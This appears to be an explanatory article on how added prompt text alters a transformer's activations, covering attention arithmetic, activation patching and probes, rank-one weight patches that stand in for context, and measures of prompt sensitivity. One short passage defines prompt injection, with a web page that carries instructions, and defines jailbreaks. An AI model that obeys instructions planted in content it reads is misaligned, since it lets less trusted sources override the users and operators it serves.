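# How prompt context alters a transformer's computation: prompt sensitivity, steering and attacks through the context

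## What happens inside a transformer when text is added to its prompt?

A large language model is a neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete.

Almost all such models are transformers, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Training sets a transformer's weights, the numbers that govern its computation. The weights stay the same while the model answers, but the context varies. The context consists of all the tokens the model can read when it predicts the next one: the operator's system prompt, the user's messages, any documents that software has retrieved, and the model's own output so far. A model that would answer an English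 question in English will usually answer it in French if "Reply in French" is added to the start of its context. Researchers call this in-context learning. Since the weights are the same with or without the added words, the difference must lie in the activations, the vectors that the model computes for each token at each layer.

### The path of one token

Most chat models are decoder-only transformers, in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole computation, which has only a few main steps.

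The model first looks up the token's embedding, a vector learned for that token in training. The embedding is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector that every later component reads and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) developed this way of describing transformers. According to the paper, the vector contains hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in the largest, and whatever a layer writes into the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it.

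Each layer makes two additions. If $h_i$ is the residual stream of token $i$ on entering a layer, then

$$\tilde{h}_i = h_i + \mathrm{Attn}(h_1, \ldots, h_i), \qquad h_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde{h}_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{h}_i).$$

(The equations leave out a normalisation step, which rescales the vector before each part.)

The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head has its own learned matrices, and with them it turns every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The query of token $i$ determines what the head looks for on that token's behalf. The key of token $j$ determines how well token $j$ matches, and its value is the information that the head will copy if it does. The head's output for token $i$ is a weighted average of values:

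$$o_i = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j}{\sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \exp\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and the quantity inside the exponential is the score. The number $w_{ij}$ is an unnormalised weight. Dividing by the sum of all the weights turns them into shares that add up to one, an operation known as softmax. For all tokens at once, the same formula reads

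$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

with the rule about later tokens applied to the scores. In a small numerical illustration from *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the last of three tokens takes 30.9 percent of its output from the first token, 44.0 percent from the second and 25.1 percent from itself. A further matrix converts each head's output to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds the results in.

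The second part of the layer, the MLP, is a feed-forward network that processes one token's vector at a time. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common interpretation of the MLP as a memory, in which some weights detect patterns in the vector and others add stored content when a pattern is present. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final token's vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns those scores into next-token probabilities.

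### How added text reaches later tokens

In a transformer, only attention moves information between tokens. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes attention heads as reading from the streams of all tokens up to the current one, and MLPs as reading only from the current token's stream. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the role of attention with a transformer that has no layers. It can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but it predicts from the current token alone, so earlier text cannot affect its predictions.

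Text in a prompt also affects only the activations at its own positions and later ones. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves by induction over layers that the activations at the positions of an opening prompt depend on that prompt alone, because those positions cannot attend to anything after them. An instruction at the start of a conversation therefore has the same keys and values whatever question follows, although the queries from later tokens differ. An instruction placed after the question cannot change the activations of the question's tokens.

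Inserting text at the front of a prompt shifts the position of every later token. Some models add a position vector to each embedding, so the shift changes those tokens' starting vectors. Many others use rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. *A Categorical Atlas* shows that position then affects the score between two later tokens only through the distance between them. Text at the front shifts both tokens equally, so it doesn't change that part of the score.

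*KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) distinguishes two phases in running a transformer. In the prefill phase, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and stores every token's keys and values at each layer in the key-value cache. In the decode phase, it processes one new token at a time, adds that token's key and value to the cache, and compares the token's query with all the cached keys, including those from the start of the prompt. The cache saves the model from recomputing old keys and values, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains, but it takes more memory as the text grows.

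If "Reply in French" occupies the first few positions, the five-thousandth token can still attend to it directly, using the keys and values that the model computed at the start. The instruction can also act indirectly. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, note that changing the generated tokens affects later generation because those tokens become part of the context. Once the answer has opened with a French sentence, later tokens can attend to that sentence too.

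### A worked example

Suppose an attention head gives two tokens equal scores, each with an unnormalised weight of 1. Their value vectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so the head outputs their average, $(0.5, 0.5)$.

Now someone adds a token to the context, with an unnormalised weight of 2 and the value $(-1, 1)$. The weights sum to 4, and the output becomes

$$\frac{1\,(1,0) + 1\,(0,1) + 2\,(-1,1)}{4} = (-0.25,\ 0.75).$$

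Two different things have happened. The added token has contributed new information, in the form of its own value times its share: $0.5 \times (-1, 1) = (-0.5, 0.5)$. It has also taken weight away from the tokens that were there before. Their joint share has fallen from all of the output to half of it, so that their contribution shrinks from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(0.25, 0.25)$. The two parts add up to the new output. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, write the same split in general form. For one added token it is

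$$o^{\text{new}} = (1 - \alpha)\, o^{\text{old}} + \alpha\, v^{\text{added}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the added token's share of the total weight, here one half.

The second effect changes the output even when the added token supplies nothing. If the token's value had been $(0, 0)$, the output would still have dropped to $(0.25, 0.25)$. Conversely, a token whose value equaled the old output would have left this head's output unchanged, however much weight it received.

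The same arithmetic applies to whole passages. *Context Memorization for Efficient Long Context Generation* (2026) uses the fact that, for a given query, the attention output over two joined blocks of text exactly equals a weighted average of the outputs from attending to each block separately. Each block's weight in that average depends on the total attention it attracts, whether it is a long document or a single word.

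The added token's share depends on the weights of the other tokens. If the head in the example had been reading 98 tokens of weight 1, the added token would have contributed 2 percent of the output instead of 50 percent. *LaPA$^2$* (2025) calls this effect attention dilution. When scores follow the same distribution at every position, the expected share of a fixed opening text equals its length divided by the length of the whole sequence. Measured attention on such opening texts closely followed a curve of that shape. Assuming the same distribution everywhere is still a simplification, because a head whose query strongly matches an instruction's keys can still give that instruction a large share among thousands of other tokens.

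The formula describes a single head whose other inputs stay fixed, but in a model with many layers those inputs change. The first layer's altered output changes the later tokens' residual streams, and the next layer computes new queries, keys and values from those streams. Added text can thus change how later tokens attend to one another, as well as how they attend to the addition. Researchers have disagreed about how much this matters for prefix-tuning, a method that trains vectors placed before the input while the model's weights stay frozen. Petrov and colleagues concluded that a prefix can only bias a layer's output and cannot reshape the pattern of attention over the input. Wang and colleagues later accepted this for shallow transformers, but in experiments on large language models they found that prefixes changed attention patterns significantly, and that longer prefixes changed them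 more. Their prefixes were trained vectors, which need not correspond to any words. However, attention heads process these vectors and ordinary text in the same way, so there is little reason to expect the effect of ordinary text to be limited to the first layer's simple sum.

### Tools for tracing the effect of context

The most direct way to find out what a piece of context does is to run the model with and without it. Ferrando and colleagues describe a version that compares outputs, in which the change in an answer's probability when a token is removed serves as an estimate of that token's importance. The same comparison works on activations. The context vector for a piece of context is an attention layer's output with that piece minus its output without it. In the example above, treating the one head as the whole layer, it is $(-0.25, 0.75) - (0.5, 0.5) = (-0.75, 0.25)$. Token patches,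 which are weight changes that stand in for a removed piece of context at one particular token, start from this difference.

Comparing activations from two runs usually reveals many differences, but it does not show which of them change the answer. To find those, researchers use activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the first prompt and saves an activation, such as the output of one MLP, then runs the second prompt with the saved output in place of the corresponding one and checks whether "Paris" has become more likely relative to "Rome". Repeating this across the layers locates the parts of the model that carry the landmark's identity. It does not identify parts that handle what the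 two prompts have in common, such as the expectation of a place name, because their activations hardly differ.

When one prompt produces a behaviour and a corrupted version does not, copying activations from the good run into the corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the original activations were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's output alone brings "Prize" back, so a researcher who stopped there would miss the head, but corrupting the parts one at a time finds both.

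Patching can also understate a component's importance because some models have backup heads that take over when a researcher disrupts the usual ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70 percent of the loss. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of corrupted prompt and metric can also change the conclusion in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

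A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a property can be read from a model's activations. The researcher collects activations for examples with known labels, such as true and false answers, and fits a weighted sum of each activation's entries that separates the labels. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in that layer, but showing that the model uses it requires patching or some other intervention.

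A probe may also detect something other than its label. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues, working mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B, fitted a probe to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions, with nothing else in the context. The probe separated the two cleanly on new questions. The researchers then put a short exchange before the questions, in which the user announced that today was "opposite day" and the model gave a few reversed answers. The probe now scored non-factual answers as more factual than factual ones. Lampinen and colleagues thought it plausible that the probe was detecting which answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true one.

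Probes of this kind, and much other work in the field, assume the linear representation hypothesis, which says that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. An old example comes from word embeddings, where adding a fixed "male to female" vector to the embedding of "king" gives a vector close to the embedding of "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, that some are. The strong form is false on present evidence, because language models represent the days of the week in a circle. Many cases support the weak form, but each covers a particular concept in a particular model, and none guarantees that other concepts or models will follow the same pattern.

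The hypothesis also combines several claims, some of which can be true when others are false. One is that a linear probe can measure a concept. Another is that adding a vector to the activations can change the concept, which is the premise of steering vectors. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the hypothesis a family of hypotheses. Whether a concept appears to be encoded linearly can also depend on how it is defined. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time. Probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 percent, because the model encoded the board linearly in terms of "mine" and "yours".

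### Black-box and white-box access

Researchers' choice among these tools depends on their access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs, and white-box access as full access to the system, including its weights and activations. With black-box access, a researcher can reword a prompt or delete a sentence from it and record how the answers change, but patching and probing need the activations. Grey-box access lies in between and may include, for example, the probabilities behind each sampled token. The term is not settled, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for investigators who have a deployed system's logs and system prompts but no access to the model's internals.

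Outside researchers have white-box access mainly to models whose developers publish the weights, as Google does with Gemma. For many commercial models, they can observe only text. A mechanism found in an open model may well exist in a closed one, but black-box tests can show only that the closed model behaves as if it had that mechanism.

### Rewording, evidence and attempts at control

Attention applies the same formula to every token in the context, regardless of who wrote it or why. People judge the resulting changes in behaviour very differently depending on what kind of text was added or altered.

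A user may reword a request without changing its meaning, for example by writing "Please answer in French" instead of "Reply in French". The tokens differ, and so do their keys and values, but the answer should be equally good either way. If the quality of the answer depends on the wording, the model shows prompt sensitivity, which is a defect.

A model's answer should change when the added text contains relevant evidence. For example, if a user asks when a shop closes and then pastes in its new opening hours, the model would be wrong to repeat its earlier answer.

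Other text is added to take control of the model. For example, a web page that a user has asked the model to summarise may contain an instruction to do something else. This is prompt injection, in which the model obeys text from a less trusted source as if it came from a more trusted one. The model has to read the page to summarise it, but it should use the page as information and not follow the instructions in it. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to do something it was trained to refuse.

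## Can the effect of a prompt be written as a change to the model's weights?

The effect of a prompt can be written as a change to the model's weights for one token at a time. If someone deletes a passage from the prompt, changing the MLP weights can make the model compute exactly the same output for a given token as it did with the passage in place. The next token generally needs a different change. Researchers found this while working on an older and bolder idea, that a transformer reading examples in its context is in effect training itself on them.

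### In-context learning as gradient descent

Models are usually trained by gradient descent, which measures the model's error on some examples and then takes a small step, changing the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attention layer can produce the result of such a step without changing its own weights. Their construction, restated in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023), uses linear attention, a simplified form that omits the softmax and multiplies each value directly by the product of query and key. Each token in the context holds an input and its correct answer. The token's key is the input, and its value is the error that some starting model would make on that input.

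Suppose the rule to learn is $y = 2x$ and the context holds the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$. The starting model has a single weight of 0, so it predicts 0 for every input. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.2 raises the weight to 1, so the model predicts 3 for a new input of 3. The right answer is 6, and more steps would get closer to it. The attention layer computes the same prediction from a weighted sum of the starting model's errors on the two examples. The errors are $-2$ and $-4$, and the products of the examples' keys with the query are 3 and 6, so the weighted sum is $-30$. Multiplying by the learning rate and dividing by the number of examples gives $-3$, and subtracting this from the starting prediction of 0 gives 3.

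*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) showed in theory that training finds weights of this kind for simplified transformers that learn from random linear regression problems. According to the summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), such a transformer at the optimum carries out one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which rescales the gradient before applying it. Each further attention layer can add another step. Dai and colleagues (2023) made the claim about large language models and described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples). *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) considers the analogy limited to a mathematical equivalence, which was proved for linear attention.

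Shen and colleagues objected that proving what some weights can do does not show what the weights of a real language model do. The transformers in the supporting experiments had trained only on sequences of problems like the test problems, whereas language models acquire in-context learning by predicting ordinary text. The constructed weights also look unlike real ones. At the width of LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, more than 99.99 percent of the entries in the key and query matrices would have to be zero, and the real matrices have far fewer near-zero entries. The argument from sparsity is weaker than it looks, because the same computation in rotated coordinates would need matrices with hardly any zeros. A more serious problem is that the construction divides by the number of examples, with no explanation of how a trained model would obtain that number.

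Shen and colleagues' best argument against equating in-context learning with gradient descent is that the two respond differently to the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a batch averages the error over all the examples, so shuffling them makes no difference, whereas a language model processes them in sequence and its answers depend on their order. Shen and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B with ten orderings of eight examples from a news classification task and found that in-context learning and gradient descent differed in their sensitivity to order. In wider comparisons across datasets and numbers of examples, the two also changed the model's output probabilities differently. Shen and colleagues left the equivalence open as a hypothesis, and other researchers prefer to describe in-context learning as Bayesian inference about the task.

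### The smallest exact patch

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, dropped most of the assumptions behind the earlier proofs. Their theorem does not require linear attention, regression problems or examples in the prompt. Its simplest version covers one attention layer followed by an MLP, without the residual connection that carries the attention output past the MLP.

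Take one token and one passage of context. Let $a$ be the attention output for the token without the passage, and let $d$ be the context vector, so that the output with the passage is $a + d$. The MLP starts by multiplying its input by a weight matrix $W$, and its later steps depend only on the product. A changed matrix $W + M$ can therefore stand in for the passage if it does to $a$ what $W$ does to $a + d$:

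$$(W + M)\,a = W(a + d), \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad M a = W d.$$

Many matrices $M$ satisfy this equation. Dherin and colleagues choose the smallest, as measured by the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They find it with Lagrange multipliers, but one can also find it row by row. The product of each row of $M$ with $a$ has to equal the corresponding entry of $Wd$. The shortest row that achieves this points along $a$, because any part at right angles to $a$ would add length without changing the product. Stacking the rows gives

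$$M = \frac{(W d)\, a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}.$$

This is the minimal token patch. Every row is a multiple of the same vector, so the matrix has rank one, the lowest rank a non-zero matrix can have. The formula requires $a$ to be non-zero, because any matrix times the zero vector is zero.

For a small example, let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

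With the context, the MLP receives $a + d = (2, 0)$, and $W$ turns this into $(2, 0)$. Without the context, $W$ turns $a$ into $(1, 2)$. To build the patch, we need $Wd = (1, -2)$ and $\lVert a \rVert^2 = 2$:

$$M = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W + M = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.5 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

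The patched matrix sends $(1, 1)$ to $(2, 0)$, just as the full context would. It sends $(1, -1)$ to $(1, -2)$, as the original $W$ does, because the patch leaves the output unchanged for every vector at right angles to $a$.

### Why another token needs another patch

On any other vector $a'$, the patch has an effect proportional to the overlap between $a'$ and $a$:

$$M a' = W d \;\frac{a \cdot a'}{\lVert a \rVert^2}.$$

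Suppose that a second token's attention output without the context is $(1, 0)$, and that the context shifts it by the same $d$ as before. With the full context, the result would be $W(2, -1) = (2, -2)$. The patched matrix changes the result from $(1, 0)$ to $(1.5, -1)$, which is half of the required change. For a third token whose attention output without the context is $(1, -1)$, the patch would not change the result.

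In a real model, $d$ also varies from token to token, because each token's query determines how strongly it attends to the passage. For example, "Reply in French" may have a large effect on the first token of the answer and almost none on a token that completes a surname.

A patch larger than the minimal one can serve several tokens. In the example, the patched matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ -2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

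gives the right result for both $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$. It treats $(0, 1)$, however, as though there were no context. Two independent vectors use up all the freedom that a matrix acting on two-dimensional inputs has. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a single matrix can satisfy many more tokens exactly, but the number of different tokens in different surroundings is larger still. Dherin and colleagues cite a proof by Chen and colleagues (2024) that the attention weights of a standard transformer cannot absorb a context exactly, and they present the MLP as the place where exact absorption works. It works there because their patch may change with every token. They themselves take this dependence as a sign that no single weight update can represent a context exactly.

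### From one layer to a working model

In a full transformer, the residual stream also carries the attention output past the MLP. Patching $W$ corrects what the MLP computes, but $d$ is still missing from the stream. Dherin and colleagues therefore also add $d$ to the MLP's output bias, so this part of the patch resembles a steering vector.

Each layer needs its own pair of patches. The token enters the first layer with the same embedding whether or not the context is present, so the first pair can make that layer's output the same as it would be with the context. The second layer then receives the same vector as it would with the context, but it has no context tokens to attend to. A second pair of patches makes up for their absence, and the procedure continues to the last layer. The vectors inside the patched model therefore differ from those in an unpatched run on the shortened prompt.

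Dherin and colleagues checked the result on a 10-layer transformer they had trained to do linear regression from examples in its context. Over 100 test problems, the layers' outputs with the context matched their outputs with the patches in its place to about $10^{-6}$. An exact identity has to pass such a test, so the agreement mainly confirms that rounding errors do not build up over ten layers. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the theorem to every token position and to the arrangement of normalisation steps that most language models use, and found a similarly close match in a 5-layer regression transformer. They also found that, for a given problem, the pattern of similarities between different tokens' patches looked much the same in every layer, while the last token's patches in different layers showed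 no consistent relation.

Many current models lack the bias vector that the second patch needs. Their MLPs are also gated, so two matrices process the input in parallel and the MLP multiplies the results entry by entry. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) derives the patches for such models. Each of the two input matrices gets a rank-one patch of the form above, computed after normalisation. In Gemma models, the missing $d$ can go into the scale vector that multiplies each entry of the MLP's output in a final normalisation step. Each entry of the scale vector changes by the corresponding entry of $d$ divided by the same entry of the MLP's unscaled output.

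The division works only if every one of those outputs is non-zero. Outputs close to zero also cause trouble in practice, because they require very large changes to the scale, which lead to noticeable errors in low-precision arithmetic. Goldwaser and colleagues devised a more stable version that makes most of the change in the MLP's last weight matrix and only a small remainder in the scale vector. In models such as Llama and Falcon, $d$ can be absorbed directly into that last matrix. An exact patch could be impossible if a model normalised the MLP's output without a trainable scale, but Goldwaser and colleagues know of no real model built that way.

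They tested the method on the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 with short writing prompts, such as a request for a Martian weather forecast in the voice of an irritated robot. For every new token, they computed fresh patches to replace the prompt and everything the model had written so far. In 32-bit arithmetic, the patched model chose the same tokens as the original model with its prompt. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, the basic method matched 87.5 percent of the tokens and the stable version matched all of them. After any mismatch, the patched model had to continue from the original's token, so the percentage measures agreement at each step. The outputs could have diverged more if the patched model had continued from its own tokens. With Falcon-7B, the basic method matched every token in both formats. The method also worked on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 when the context included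 an image.

### What the identity explains

Dherin and colleagues state that their result holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained transformer. An untrained transformer cannot learn a task from examples, but every prompt it is given still has token patches. The existence of the patches therefore cannot explain why trained models learn in context.

The theorem also covers layers other than attention, such as recurrent layers, which read a sequence while updating a single running state. Dherin and colleagues replaced the attention layer in a small regression model with a recurrent one and tracked the patches as they added examples. Each new example changed the patch less than the one before when the model used attention, but the patches kept changing erratically with the recurrent layer. The researchers suggest this explains why recurrent networks are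 worse at in-context learning. But they calculate the patches from the layer's outputs, so erratic patches show that the outputs are erratic but don't explain why.

The formula does not predict what a prompt will do either, because finding $d$ requires a run that already has the context. The algorithm of Goldwaser and colleagues also begins by running the full prompt and recording the output of every layer. The hardware never performs the weight update. Dherin and colleagues call the context vector an analytical device and compare it to the interventions used to measure a component's causal effect.

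The theorem also doesn't show that MLPs store the context. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many weight changes produce the same output. In theory, changing the last layer alone could reproduce the effect of the whole prompt, although this caused numerical trouble when they tried it. Some models, such as GPT-J, run attention and the MLP in parallel, so the MLP does not receive the attention output of its own layer. Even in these models, one can write the contribution of attention as a change to the MLP's weights, so writing an effect this way does not show which part of the model produced it.

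The link to gradient descent needs the same caution. If we add the context tokens one at a time and calculate the patch after each, we get a sequence of weight matrices $W_0, W_1, W_2, \ldots$ Dherin and colleagues show that each step in this sequence is a gradient-descent step on some loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. They then concede that this is a matter of algebra, because it is true of any sequence of matrices at all. If a step adds the matrix $G_i$, define the loss

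$$L_i(W) = -\frac{1}{h}\,\mathrm{trace}(G_i^{\top} W).$$

The loss has gradient $-G_i / h$, so a gradient-descent step with learning rate $h$ adds exactly $G_i$. This loss changes at every step, and writing it down requires already knowing the step, whereas in ordinary training the loss comes first and determines the steps. For linear attention with specially chosen weights, the losses are the squared errors on the regression examples, so the construction of von Oswald and colleagues is a special case.

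Dherin and colleagues have one piece of experimental evidence that the patches resemble real learning. They took a trained one-layer regression transformer and computed its patches for growing numbers of examples. Separately, they fine-tuned the same MLP matrix on the same examples, one at a time, with a tuned learning rate. Test error fell in a similar way under both procedures, and the two kinds of weight change pointed in similar directions, which the algebra does not guarantee. However, the model had been trained on regression problems, the setting where the gradient-descent account already had support and which Shen and colleagues criticised as unrepresentative. Their own comparisons on LLaMA-7B found that in-context learning and gradient descent behaved differently. Goldwaser and colleagues, whose paper shares several authors with the original, warn that being able to write a context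 as weight changes does not imply that the transformer runs a learning algorithm of that kind.

### Patches that can be reused

A fixed patch, by contrast, is computed once and applied to every token. It can fail to reproduce the prompt's effect, so testing it reveals something about that effect. Dherin and colleagues fitted a fixed patch for a one-layer regression transformer. They held the context constant, computed the exact patches for up to 100 different queries, and used least squares to find the single matrix that best reproduced all their effects. With few queries, the fixed patch fitted those queries but did worse on 100 new ones. As the number of queries grew, the gap narrowed and the output on new queries approached that of the model with the full context.

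Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, applied the idea to Gemma 3 1B. For a given instruction they collect a few worked examples, and run each one with the instruction and without it, keeping the answer in the text both times. The comparison yields an $a_i$ and a $d_i$ for every token. The best single replacement for the vectors $d_i$, again by least squares, is their average, which Mazzawi and colleagues call the thought vector. The thought matrix is the $M$ that brings $M a_i$ as close as possible to $W d_i$ over all the tokens:

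$$M = \Big(\sum_i W d_i\, a_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_i a_i a_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

The inverse exists only if the vectors $a_i$ span the whole activation space. With few examples they may not, and a small penalty on the size of $M$ then makes the problem solvable. At each layer in turn, the algorithm compares the original model run with the instruction to the partly patched model run without it, then adds the new vector and matrix to the weights. Since Gemma has no bias, the thought vector goes into the MLP's last matrix.

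The table gives the scores that Mazzawi and colleagues report, in percent. The translation scores measure similarity of meaning, and the others measure accuracy.

| Task | Original model with the prompt | Patched model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying three single-digit numbers | 100 | 100 |
| Translating French words into English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Translating Spanish words into English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
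| Naming a country's capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Looking up entries in an invented 8-entry dictionary | 100 | 99 |
| Looking up entries in an invented 32-entry dictionary | 100 | 91 |

Ten examples were enough for the arithmetic tasks and for a patch that made the model rewrite toxic sentences politely. The share of sentences classed as toxic fell from 90.5 percent in the originals to 6.7 percent in the prompted model's rewrites and 6.2 percent in the patched model's. However, the patched model's rewrites were less similar to human-written versions, scoring 62 against 68 with the prompt. Mazzawi and colleagues describe the patches as comparable to full prompting. That is fair for arithmetic and nearly so for translating single words, but on capitals the patched model's accuracy was about two fifths lower than the prompted model's.

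The dictionary task showed a more general weakness, which is that the patches worked less well when questions were worded in new ways. Mazzawi and colleagues fitted each patch on a few fixed wordings, such as asking for the value of a given key, and then tested it on others, such as asking what the dictionary stored under that key. Accuracy fell from 100 to 83 percent for dictionaries of 4 entries, from 98 to 53 percent for 16 entries and from 91 to 43 percent for 32. They attribute the drop to overfitting, and the way attention works suggests why a fixed patch would be prone to it. When the dictionary is in the context, a new wording produces new queries, which can still pick out the right entry by its key. The fixed patch contains no keys to search, so how well it works depends on how much the new wording's activations overlap with those of the questions used to fit it.

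## How much do answers depend on the wording of a prompt?

A fixed patch fitted to one wording of a question can fail on another. Rewording has less effect on models that have the whole prompt in their context, but it can still change their answers. In tests of commercial models released since 2025, a paraphrase without typing errors usually changed average accuracy by less than six percentage points, and often by less than one, while typing errors lowered it by five to fifteen points. Earlier studies reported far larger effects, some of which came from weaker models and some from scoring methods that marked correct answers as wrong.

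### Ways of rewording a prompt

Researchers alter prompts in several ways that should leave the answer unchanged. They can paraphrase the request or change parts of the template around the question, such as the instruction before it, the labels on the answer options ("A:" or "(1)"), the punctuation or the spacing. They can add typing errors that leave the words readable to people. They can also shuffle the worked examples in a few-shot prompt or the options in a multiple-choice question. A hint from the user about the right answer differs from these changes because it adds content to the prompt.

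Some changes to a prompt affect a model's accuracy much more than others. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on problems about which things are in front of or behind others. Shuffling the premises changed the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting the premises fully, which included turning statements such as "A is in front of B" into "B is behind A", lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5. The two statements are logically equivalent, but getting from one to the other takes a step of reasoning, so a rewrite can make a problem harder without changing its answer.

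### Measures of prompt sensitivity

The simplest measure is the spread between the best and the worst prompt. If $A_p$ is a model's accuracy with prompt $p$, then

$$\text{spread} = \max_p A_p - \min_p A_p.$$

The spread depends on only two of the prompts, and it can only grow as researchers try more of them. The variance uses all $n$ prompts:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\left(A_p - \bar{A}\right)^2,$$

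where $\bar{A}$ is the mean accuracy. Many papers report its square root, the standard deviation.

Both measures start from averages over a whole set of questions, and an average can stay level while individual answers change. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, proposed the PromptSensiScore (PSS), which compares answers question by question. Let $Y_i(p)$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly with prompt $p$, and 0 if it does not. For open-ended tasks, $Y_i(p)$ can be a quality grade between 0 and 1. The score averages the differences over all pairs of prompts, and then over all $N$ questions:

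$$S_i = \frac{\sum_{p<q} \left|Y_i(p) - Y_i(q)\right|}{\binom{n}{2}}, \qquad \mathrm{PSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i.$$

When answers are marked as either right or wrong, PSS is the probability that, on a random question, one of two randomly chosen prompts gets a right answer and the other a wrong one. Zhuo and colleagues regard a score below 0.1 as a sign of high robustness.

The table shows three invented models, each tested on the same four questions with four prompts.

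| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with prompt 1 | question 4 | none | question 1 |
| Wrong answers with prompt 2 | question 4 | none | question 2 |
| Wrong answers with prompt 3 | question 4 | none | question 3 |
| Wrong answers with prompt 4 | question 4 | all four | question 4 |
| Mean accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy with the worst prompt | 75% | 0% | 75% |
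| Spread | 0 points | 100 points | 0 points |
| Questions right with every prompt | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| PSS | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The mean is the same for all three models, but anyone who happened to use prompt 4 would find Model B useless. Model C answers no question correctly in all four wordings, but the spread and the variance don't show this because its accuracy is the same with every prompt. PSS does show it. Each question gets three right answers and one wrong one, so three of the six pairs of prompts disagree, which gives a PSS of 0.5. But PSS is also 0.5 for Model B, so it doesn't show that all of B's errors come from one prompt.

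Real models can behave like Model C. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, adding irrelevant statements to the problems changed 14.8 percent of GPT-5-mini's answers from right to wrong and 14.6 percent from wrong to right. Its accuracy therefore hardly changed, even though more than a quarter of its answers did.

### The early findings

In 2022, Lu and colleagues reported that reordering a few examples in the prompt could take models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families from nearly the best published accuracy on a text classification task to random guessing. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues changed only the prompt's format, such as its casing, spaces and separators, and found that the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B in few-shot tests differed by up to 76 points between formats.

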